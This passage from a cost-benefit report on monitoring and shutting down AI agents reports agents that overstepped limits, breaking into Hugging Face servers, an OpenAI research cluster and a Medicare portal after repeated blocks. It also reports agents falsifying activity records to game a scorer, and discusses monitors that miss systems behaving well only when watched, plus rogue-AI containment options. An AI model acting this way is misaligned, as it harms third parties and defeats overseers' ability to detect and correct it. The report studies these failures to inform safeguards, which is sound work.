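If "a few hours" means four, the number of agents at first doubled about every 42 minutes. At that pace it would have reached 1,200 in about three more hours, but it took five days, even though OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The early growth is therefore little help in predicting the later growth. Stopping the agents on the first evening would still have been worth far more than stopping them on 11 July, because none had broken into Hugging Face by that first evening.

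Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, connected it to the breach on 20 July and began stopping the evaluations. By 23 July it had shut down all known work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

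OpenAI's shutdown did not reduce Hugging Face's losses, because the breach had ended a week earlier. The attack had faded because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The shutdown did end a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If staff had then followed the new 30-minute rule, they would have prevented it. However, this tests the monitoring on an incident that OpenAI had already investigated and used to improve it, and the next failure may look different.

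People had two weeks to act after the alert of 27 June and six days after the outage alert of 5 July, so neither alert required a stop within minutes. This timeline doesn't quite support OpenAI's conclusion that safeguards need to operate at the speed of the agents. An automatic stop would have helped mainly because it would not have depended on somebody judging the alarm correctly. Seconds mattered in only one of the four incidents, PocketOS.

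On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medical spending gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's own systems failed to detect this. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found it only in August, during a wider review that the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt.

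The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. The government said that three other health-related websites may have been affected. If the portal had held patient records, the loss could have been large, and stopping the agent in August would not have undone it. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent's requests before the agent got in. A rule that paused agents after several refusals might therefore have prevented the access.

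When the operator can no longer stop the harm, the victims may still be able to limit it, but only if somebody tells them about it. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it. Australia waited much longer to be told. OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September, 84 days after its agent accessed a Medicare portal, to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The agency referred the matter to the national cybersecurity authority on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays within the government. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

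### Do monitors miss the worst failures?

OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing old activity. Nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered, or how harmful they were. The usual formula for avoided loss assumes that the failures a monitor misses are as harmful, on average, as those it catches.

Large failures often cause more disturbance, which can make them easier to detect. An outage alerted OpenAI on 5 July, for example. But an operator's monitors mostly watch its own systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its own network that had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, but it missed the damage to Hugging Face. An operator also has less power to limit damage at another company.

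Tests of Anthropic's monitoring show that some simulated attacks are much harder to catch than others. Axios reports that the company ran 40 specially designed attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor caught eight of them every time and never caught 20 of them. These counts put the average chance of catching an attack in a single trial between 23 and 47 percent. If every attack had a 23 percent chance of being caught in each trial, only about 7 percent would have escaped all ten. Half did, so running the same monitor again would not have helped with those.

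This test doesn't show that the missed attacks would have done more harm. They would have if the system avoids detection when it does something serious. An AI system that behaves well when it detects monitoring, and badly when it doesn't, would pass the drills that a firm uses to measure *d*, the probability of detection, so the measured value would describe the harmless failures. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

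The Hugging Face agents tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the activity records they evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and meant to get past an automatic scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. But a monitor that reads the same records could also miss what the agents had changed. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and, according to Axios, found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

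The cost of failing to contain the largest incidents depends on the tail exponent of the loss distribution. Suppose losses range from $1 million to $1 trillion per incident, and monitoring and shutdown together contain half of all incidents below $100 million but none above that.

| Exponent | Incidents above $100 million | Their share of the expected loss | Share of the expected loss that the measures avoid |
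|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 49.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 45% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | 52% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 25 | 97% | 1.7% |

In all four rows, the measures would contain about half of the ordinary incidents in a test. That figure is a good estimate of the share of losses avoided when the exponent is 2, but it is about 30 times too high when the exponent is 0.7. The shutdown may still pay for itself at 0.7, because avoiding 1.7 percent of an average loss of $208 million saves $3.5 million per incident. These savings are a small fraction of what the heavy tail seemed to make possible.

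More tests of the same sort can't fix this. A firm would do better to test for failures that the system has reason to hide, and to watch for effects that an agent can't easily conceal, such as unusual network traffic or outside complaints. It can also limit what an agent can do, which works whether or not a monitor notices anything.

### When a system has left the operator's control

The most extreme losses would come from an AI system that nobody can control. RAND defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relies on testing before release and on monitoring by developers, with little independent validation. The researchers warn that containment may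 fail if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and they recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and practise using them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right way to stop an incident depends on its cause. Some losses of control are accidental, such as when many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow. Breaking the connection between the systems ends the process, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those in financial markets. A system that deliberately resists control will adapt to each measure, so in that case he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe steps that people authorise. He also notes that some incidents could move faster than people can decide, which is a problem for steps that need authorisation.

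In either case, he writes, responders must remove the threat before they lift containment. OpenAI's restart in July shows what can happen otherwise, even with agents that were only trying to pass a test. A system that deliberately resisted could leave dormant copies on other machines. A shutdown then gives people time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and says a response should still work when detection is poor. This is hard to reconcile with the avoided-loss formula, because even an excellent containment plan prevents little if it starts after the system has spread. His point is more convincing for limits that are always in force, such as physical controls over power supply, because they don't depend on detection.

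If the system has already spread around the world, few options remain. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, examined three that the United States could in theory attempt alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground through electromagnetic pulses. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI system.
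- A global internet shutdown could slow the system's spread and coordination. But the internet has so many alternative routes that the shutdown would probably be incomplete, and it would severely disrupt essential services.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt down the rogue system. Such programs are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation matters most. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. His conclusion therefore applies to a system that has already spread, and we can infer little from it about stopping one that still runs on its operator's machines.

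Under the stopping rule, *p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, a late response is harder to justify because it can prevent a smaller share of the loss, *s*, and its cost, *C*, is far higher. If a stop at the data centre would prevent 70 percent of the loss and a global measure only 5 percent, the global measure would have to cost one-fourteenth as much to be equally worthwhile, but it would cost far more.

The people who decide may also need time to agree. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated meeting of senior US security officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Suppose such a group thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system is out of control. A local stop now would save 70 percent of the loss. If the group waited a day, it would know whether the system was out of control,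 but a stop would then save only 10 percent. Stopping now costs less on average than waiting if the possible loss is more than about seven times the cost of the local stop, even though four out of five such stops would be false alarms.

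## What does stopping an AI system cost?

Whether to stop a system depends partly on the cost of stopping it, *C* in the stopping rule. For the firm with the agents, this report has so far used an invented figure of $200,000. The table shows how a false stop that idles the agents for four hours could cost that much.

| Cost | At the firm with the agents | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost service | Customers' jobs stand still | $70,000 |
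| Harm to people who depend on the service | A rental company can't confirm bookings | $50,000 |
| Restart and investigation | Engineers look for a cause and repair half-finished jobs | $40,000 |
| Lost customers | Some move to a competitor | $40,000 |

The table leaves out the loss of trust in later alarms. Monitoring and shutdown save the firm about $2.95 million a year after costs. If each false stop carries a 2 percent chance that annoyed managers will turn off both for a year, the cost of a false stop rises by $59,000 on average, or almost a third.

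Some of these costs depend on how long the stop lasts. Customers mostly leave after long outages, but the firm pays for an investigation even if the agents are back in ten minutes. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that contracts promising a minimum uptime or a deadline for repairs could push a developer to bring back a dangerous model. They recommend including exceptions for emergencies in these contracts.

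### How much downtime is tolerable?

Cloud services measure reliability in "nines", so 99.9 percent uptime is three nines. In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a developer can accept far lower uptime from the powerful AI systems that do its research. If these systems were offline for one random day each week, the developer would lose at most about a seventh of their output, and probably less because other work can partly fill the gap. By the same reasoning, 10 percent downtime would reduce productivity by about 10 percent.

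| Uptime | Downtime allowed in a year | Four-hour stops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 5 minutes | None |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | None |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 2 |
| 90% | 36.5 days | 219 |

The firm's monitor causes 3.65 false stops a year, which add up to almost 15 hours of downtime. That is more than a guarantee of 99.9 percent uptime permits, but less than 2 percent of Greenblatt's allowance. A developer with that allowance could stop its research systems on weak evidence and spend a day investigating.

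Someone replying to Greenblatt's post pointed out that everyday AI tools probably need to be available 99.99% or 99.999% of the time, because even a short interruption can block a lot of valuable work. The two views are compatible because they concern different uses. If a research agent stops for four hours, its experiment finishes roughly four hours late. But a model that balances a power grid or sets drug doses has to act at particular moments, and nobody can make up the missed work later.

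The tolerable downtime also depends on whether somebody or something else can take over. A hospital could do without its appointment-booking model for a morning if receptionists can still take calls, but it could not do without its dosing model for ten minutes unless nurses were ready to take over the dosing. So the limit has to be set for each use, and one hospital may need several.

Greenblatt makes his claim only for the most dangerous or important uses, such as open-ended research. If he is right, the systems that most need monitoring are often the ones that can best tolerate interruptions. A model that controls a power grid is an exception, because it is dangerous and hard to interrupt. For such a model, restricting what it can do is more useful than a sensitive alarm.

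His estimate may be too low for some research. A stop that interrupts a long computation can destroy days of work if the system hasn't saved its progress. Even a loss of a tenth of productivity can be large. If a developer's AI systems do research worth $5 billion a year, the downtime costs $500 million a year, and the stops have to avert at least that much expected loss to pay for themselves.

### Choosing between a partial and a full stop

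O'Brien and colleagues' scenario with the 3 percent limit shows the advantages and risks of a partial stop. A user has asked one copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy concludes it needs more computing power, so it intercepts other users' requests and replaces them with parts of its own project. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of the model's answers are unrelated to what users asked. An hour later, the share is about 30 percent.

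Most of these answers go to other software, and only about one in ten reaches a person who can mark it as unsatisfactory. A limit of 3 percent of all answers would therefore trip only once about 30 percent were wrong, up to two hours after the trouble began. O'Brien and colleagues don't discuss this delay, but it shows how a seemingly strict threshold can be lax if the monitor detects few of the failures.

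Once the limit trips, the essential customers keep their service, although about 15 percent of their answers are still wrong. Their requests also help the security team find the cause, because the wrong answers all concern biology and the customers confirm that they didn't ask about it. By five o'clock the team has concluded that somebody has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the company's written plan and shuts the model down without further permission. The team later discovers that the model itself was the hacker.

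The partial stop kept essential services going and preserved evidence that a full stop would have lost. It also let the misbehaving copy run for hours while nobody knew what it was doing, which turned out to be tolerable because the copy was only trying to get computing power.

In another of their scenarios, the company goes straight to a full stop. Attackers use a leaked model to get past the filters on the company's own model, which then gives out dangerous biological information. The company considers letting approved customers keep access but decides against it because the attackers could break into those accounts too. A partial stop works only if the failure can't continue through the users who still have access.

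Suppose a full stop costs the provider and its customers $20 million, and a partial stop that keeps the system running for essential customers costs $4 million. If the failure could do $500 million of harm through those remaining customers, and a full stop would prevent all of it, the full stop is worth the extra $16 million when the probability of that harm exceeds 3.2 percent ($16 million divided by $500 million).

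### What nuclear reactors pay for stopping

Nuclear reactors have had automatic stops for decades. A reactor trip, or scram, is a sudden shutdown, usually done by rapidly inserting control rods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked these trips since 2011. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, some are automatic and operators trigger others by hand.

A reactor does not return to full power immediately after a trip. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, which compiles the regulator's reports, measures recovery in days until the reactor is back at 95 percent power. Meanwhile, the owner has to buy electricity to meet its contracts, typically for more than the plant would have earned, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Costs in Context*. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes ten days to recover and replacement power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the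 owner pays $12 million for replacement power, or less if the reactor produces some power while it recovers.

Some of this cost would have arisen without the automatic stop, because some trips follow an equipment fault that the owner would have had to repair anyway. But every unplanned trip brings investigation costs. Riti (2026) notes in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for the industry's lobby group, that each one leads to at least a follow-up inspection by the regulator.

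Riti also mentions an early performance measure that counted trips in which a plant lost its normal cooling. The regulator replaced it after several complaints, including that it might affect operators' decisions. An AI company could create a similar problem by judging its engineers on uptime, which would give them a reason to hesitate before stopping a system.

The NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants* uses a model of the electricity market to estimate what losing a reactor costs the public. It calculates prices once with the reactor running and once with the next most expensive plant in its place, and takes the difference. By the same method, the cost of stopping an AI system is the difference in value between its service and the best available replacement. Customers of a widely used AI model may have no replacement ready, whereas dozens of other power plants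 can make up for a reactor that trips.

### Do people rush to act before a stop?

Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. These circuit breakers can cause a problem that reactor trips don't, because traders know the threshold in advance. If they rush to sell before trading stops, they push prices towards the threshold and make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

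China introduced circuit breakers on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. Fortune's *China's trading day only lasted 29 minutes* (2016) describes the second day, when trading ended after 29 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. Regulators suspended the system on 8 January. Liu Jing, a professor of accounting and finance in Beijing, told Fortune that the breakers had caused panic, but he also blamed the falling currency and tension over North Korea.

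Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second trading in Chinese index futures, which are contracts on the future level of the share index. As the index approached a circuit-breaker threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, though a further fall became no more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of offers stayed the same. Approaching the same levels had no such effect in a comparison period without circuit breakers. The evidence supports a magnet effect, but the circuit breakers were in place for only four trading days.

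American evidence from March 2020, when the pandemic set off four halts in ten days, suggests the opposite. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, and finds no sign of a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders even tended to hold back just before the halts. Exchanges run the circuit breakers and took part in both studies, so they were judging their own safeguard. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the halts helped stabilise markets, even though volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose right after trading resumed.

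The different results may come from the distance between the thresholds. The table includes the first American halts, in October 1997.

| Episode | First halt | Fall that ended the day | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 30 minutes, at 4.5% | About 7% | Closed for the day after 24 minutes |
| China, 2016 | 15 minutes, at 5% | 7% | Closed for the day within 7 minutes, twice |
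| United States, 2020 | 15 minutes, at 7% | 20% | Further falls, but no second halt on any of the four days |

In 1997 and in China, traders coming out of a short halt could see that another small fall would close the market until the next day, so they had good reason to sell immediately. The MWCB Working Group reports that the closeness of the two thresholds may have added to the selling in 1997. In 2020, the next threshold was at 13 percent, and reaching it would have brought only another 15-minute halt. Three episodes are too few to show that the spacing of the thresholds made the difference, and Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, point to another difference: individual investors dominate the Chinese market.

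Customers who expect a long suspension of an AI service might also rush to submit as many jobs as they can beforehand, just when the system may be failing. Nobody seems to have measured this. A provider can reduce the incentive to rush by keeping its first suspension short and making clear that a long one will not follow automatically.

### When many services rely on one model

Stopping an AI system can itself cause heavy-tailed losses. Suppose a provider makes 1,000 stops. 999 of them pause one customer's agents and cost $200,000 each, and the other takes a widely used model offline. That stop could hit many companies at once, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 did, so the outage gives a sense of the possible loss. It cost $1.7 billion by the estimate that Henderson and colleagues used, and tens of billions according to Trout and colleagues.

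Even with the lower estimate, the average cost per stop is $1.9 million, and the single large stop accounts for about 90 percent of the total. A provider that had made only small stops would put the average at $200,000. That estimate would be too low because it leaves out rare large stops, just as a firm underestimates its losses when its record doesn't include a disaster.

So a provider needs much stronger grounds for stopping the system for everyone. If one in three alarms is correct and stopping prevents 70 percent of the loss, a stop that costs $1.7 billion pays for itself only when more than $7.3 billion is at stake. If the stop costs $20 billion, the threshold is about $86 billion.

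Stopping an AI system is less worthwhile when the stop affects far more people than the failure would. If a failure threatens all users, the possible loss grows along with the cost of the stop, so the probability above which stopping is worthwhile stays the same however many users there are. Suppose a fault in one customer's agents threatens a $5 million loss. Pausing that customer at a cost of $200,000 is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above the firm's usual threshold of 5.7 percent. Cutting off 100 customers at a cost of $20 million is not worthwhile even if the failure is certain, unless it could spread to the other customers.

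In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off all users of two AI models, although the order it received covered only some of them. According to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, explains that Anthropic couldn't control access by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers.

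Programs that relied on the models began receiving error messages that evening. According to *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours* (2026), a post on a software developers' site, customers had no time to migrate. Access returned after 19 days, and UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region were locked out for the whole period. American operators of critical infrastructure regained Mythos 5 earlier, on 26 June, according to Falcon Internet (2026). Refund claims closed on 20 June, according to *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026), so customers had to decide whether to claim before they knew when the models would return.

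No public estimate of what the suspension cost seems to exist. The suspension was probably a mild test, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. Anthropic's other models also kept working, according to the company's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Delante's *US government suspends access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that subscribers went back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The same order a year after release, or one that covered every Anthropic model, would have left many more customers without a replacement.

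### Making stops cheaper

A fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a person, takes over when the main system stops. It lowers the cost of stopping, so stopping is worth doing on weaker evidence of a problem. The table shows this effect for the firm, where stopping in time saves 70 percent of a $5 million loss.

| Arrangement | Cost of a false stop | Stop when the probability of a real failure exceeds |
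|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $200,000 | 5.7% |
| A fallback avoids 80 percent of the cost | $40,000 | 1.1% |
| Rehearsals also halve what remains | $20,000 | 0.6% |

When failures happen once in five years, 4.7 percent of the firm's alarms signal a real failure. The firm should ignore those alarms unless it has a fallback, in which case it should stop its agents each time. Even with two failures a year, the fallback would save $160,000 on each of about 5.5 stops, or roughly $870,000 a year. Based on these savings alone, the firm should pay no more than that each year for the fallback.

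A fallback has to be free of the fault that caused the stop. In O'Brien and colleagues' antiviral scenario, the company refuses to bring back its earlier models until it has checked whether they can misbehave in the same way. In the meantime, customers would need another company's model, non-AI software or people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers in advance and to contact safety-critical customers first when they shut a model down.

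When an AI provider stops its model, other providers may not have enough capacity for all its customers. If three providers of equal size share the market and one stops, each of the others needs 50 percent more capacity to take over its customers. A fallback that works when one customer firm has a problem could therefore fail when a third of the market needs it at once, which is when it matters most. Customers with urgent work should get the available capacity first.

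Providers can also stop in stages, starting with the part of the service where the failure seems to be. To do this, they need a way to separate users and uses in place before anything goes wrong. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to identify them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality, as well as plans for keeping the business running. Companies pay for such controls every day but save money from them only when a service has to stop.

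Rehearsals can reveal problems that would otherwise appear only during a shutdown. American exchanges and the firms that distribute their prices test the circuit breakers four times a year. While preparing a test in 2019, they discovered that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening after a day-long halt, and that a data system would have rejected closing prices during such a halt. The exchanges corrected both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The MWCB Working Group attributes this partly to experience with the first three, although prices had also fallen more gradually before the fourth.

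Greenblatt recommends shutdown drills for AI for the same reason, since they can reveal unknown uses that a sudden stop would harm. A one-hour drill every month takes 12 hours a year, which is a tiny part of his 10 percent but exceeds the roughly 8.8 hours of annual downtime that 99.9 percent availability allows. A service with that target can still run the drills if its fallback takes over during them, which also tests the fallback.

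## How can the case be judged when nobody knows the probability of disaster?

The firm can measure the cost of a shutdown by running a drill, but it can't measure the yearly chance of a disaster that way because it has never had one. Experts can guess, but nuclear engineers' estimates of how often the largest accidents would happen were off by a factor of about a hundred.

Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem. The analyst calculates how likely a disaster must be for the safeguard to pay for itself, then asks whether the real probability could be that high. If a safeguard breaks even at one disaster in 3,000 years, it pays for itself whether the true rate is one in 50 years or one in 500, so nobody needs to know which is right.

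### The break-even formula

break-even probability = yearly cost / loss avoided if the disaster occurs

The loss avoided is the size of the disaster times the share the safeguard prevents. The firm pays $1 million a year to run its monitor and $0.73 million for false stops, a total of $1.73 million. If monitoring and shutdown would prevent half of a $100 million loss, the break-even probability of disaster is $1.73 million divided by $50 million, or about 3.5 percent a year. This calculation applies the stopping rule to a year instead of a single alarm.

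| Size of the disaster | Half the loss avoided | 5 percent avoided | 0.5 percent avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 29 | 1 in 3 | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 29 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 2,900 |

If two safeguards cost the same, one that prevents 0.5 percent of the loss from a $1 trillion disaster breaks even at the same probability as one that prevents half of the loss from a $10 billion disaster. Each would prevent $5 billion in losses. An argument based only on the size of the disaster is therefore incomplete, because it omits the share of the loss that the safeguard would prevent. That share is also more doubtful than the size, since monitors may miss the worst failures and a shutdown can't recover leaked data.

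The firm should first subtract what the safeguard saves on ordinary failures from the safeguard's cost. If those savings are $1 million a year, preventing disasters has to cover only the remaining $0.73 million, and the break-even probability for a $10 billion loss falls from 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 6,800. With two $5 million failures a year, ordinary savings cover the whole cost, so the firm can justify the safeguard without considering disasters.

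People who disagree about the probability can still use the result if they average their estimates correctly. Suppose one engineer puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the firm trusts both engineers equally, it should use the ordinary average, about 1 in 2,000, and at that probability the safeguard pays for itself. Using the geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, would lead the firm to conclude wrongly that it doesn't. The ordinary average comes almost entirely from the higher estimate, so the firm should examine that estimate first.

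### Is one in 290,000 a low bar?

A probability of 1 in 290,000 sounds so small that most people would assume the real one is higher. Few people have any feeling for such numbers, however, and it helps to convert them into something observable. Suppose 10,000 firms run agents like these and each of them is exactly at break-even, with half the loss avoided. Together they would then cause:

- about 350 disasters of $100 million every year,
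- three or four disasters of $10 billion every year, or
- one disaster of $1 trillion every 29 years.

Companies may be hiding some $100 million losses, but they could hardly hide several $10 billion losses a year. Nothing in the public record suggests that AI agents cause that many. So the risk of a $10 billion disaster can't by itself justify spending $1.73 million a year at the average firm today, although it might at a firm whose agents can reach a power grid.

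Companies have run such agents for only a few years, which is too short a time to rule out one trillion-dollar disaster every 29 years. The case for the safeguard at an average firm would then depend entirely on the kind of disaster we know least about. It would also depend on the assumption that the firm's own monitor could prevent half of a trillion-dollar loss.

Whether shutdown and monitoring appear to pay for themselves can depend on the size of disaster considered. Each tenfold increase in the loss lowers the break-even probability tenfold, but the real probability falls by a factor that depends on the tail exponent, which measures how quickly larger losses become rarer. If a firm has a 1 percent chance a year of an incident above $100 million, its chance of one above $1 billion is about 0.3 percent if the exponent is 0.5, but 0.01 percent if it is 2. Considering the larger loss therefore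 strengthens the case for the controls under the first assumption and weakens it under the second.

| Loss of at least | Break-even probability | Actual probability, exponent 0.7 | Actual probability, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 29 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 100 million |

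At an exponent of 0.7, the safeguard fails the test for a $100 million disaster, barely passes for a $10 billion one and passes easily for a $1 trillion one. An analyst who wants to approve it can do so by choosing a large enough disaster. At an exponent of 1.5, larger disasters make the case weaker. With break-even analysis, the analyst doesn't have to estimate one probability exactly, but still needs some idea of how fast probabilities fall as disasters get larger.

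### RAND's cost-benefit logic for AI disasters

Jackson and Frelinger applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). According to RAND, which published the paper, it uses cost-benefit logic to work out what must be true for prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that the scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, and that even the largest scenario stays well below a national or global catastrophe.

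That range is useful because it covers losses seen in other fields. If the firm's safeguards would prevent half the loss, they break even when a $10 million incident has about a one in three chance of happening each year, or when a $1 billion incident has a 1 in 290 chance. Someone with experience of cyber incidents can sensibly judge probabilities of that size, but a probability of 1 in 290,000 is much harder to judge.

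Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of business. He takes the idea from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, however good the safety devices are. If that is right for AI, a firm should compare the cost of its safeguards with the total it expects to lose to incidents in a year, rather than with the loss from one disaster at a time. A safeguard that costs $1.73 million and cuts that total by 5 percent breaks even when the total reaches about $35 million.

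Jackson gives an example with invented figures in which one country or company adopts advanced AI first, and another adopts it later with incident costs that are 5 percent lower and eventually overtakes the first. This result depends on Jackson's choice of cases in which the costs of AI nearly equal its benefits. If the benefits are 100 and the costs 95, cutting costs by 5 percent nearly doubles the net gain, from 5 to 9.75. If the costs are only 10, the same cut raises the net gain from 90 to 90.5, and the later adopter would need far longer to catch up.

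Jackson's recommended measures for firms include limits on how fast agents can act, monitoring of their behaviour, and kill switches for particular agents. He also wants data centre operators to be able to stop one customer's AI system without cutting off the rest. At present, a misbehaving system is hard to pick out from the others in the building, so stopping it can mean paying for an outage that affects every customer.

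### Jones's model of spending on extinction risk

The largest loss anyone has tried to analyze this way is human extinction. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as high, so spending on a similar scale might be reasonable. Jones admits that the comparison has limits, including that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

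In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk for a period of ten years. At the end of the period the disaster happens or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, they live out the rest of their lives. They place no value on future generations. Jones writes the risk with an exponential function, which is the same as

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*G*]

- δ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, 1 percent in the baseline.
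- φ is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, one half in the baseline.
- ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that disappears if society spends a whole year's GDP on it, also one half.
- *G* is total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP.

Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and reduces this somewhat because people would be ten years older if the disaster came. He then finds the level of spending at which another dollar is worth as much in consumption as in safety. In the baseline, this is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Spending that much for ten years uses 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

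| Assumption | Optimal spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of it | 12.5 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove four-fifths of the risk | 20.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 |

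Optimal spending falls when spending becomes less effective, because each dollar buys less safety, and also when it becomes much more effective, because less money is needed. In the ten million simulations, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was optimal in 65 percent of cases. That share rose to 84 percent when people also valued one future generation. Gilson puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

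How well the spending works also decides whether to spend at all. Jones derives a rule of thumb, which is that the best amount is zero when

ξ × years in the period × value of the lives at stake < 1

where the lives at stake are those that the removable risk threatens, and their value is measured in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the money were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

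### A break-even check on Jones's result

A break-even calculation is a simple test of the baseline result. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 1 percent of it for ten years costs $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it cuts each person's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points. Under the model's own formula, it cuts the risk by 0.033 points, which is worth about $3,300. At 15.8 percent of GDP, each person pays about $134,000 over the decade for a reduction worth about $33,000.

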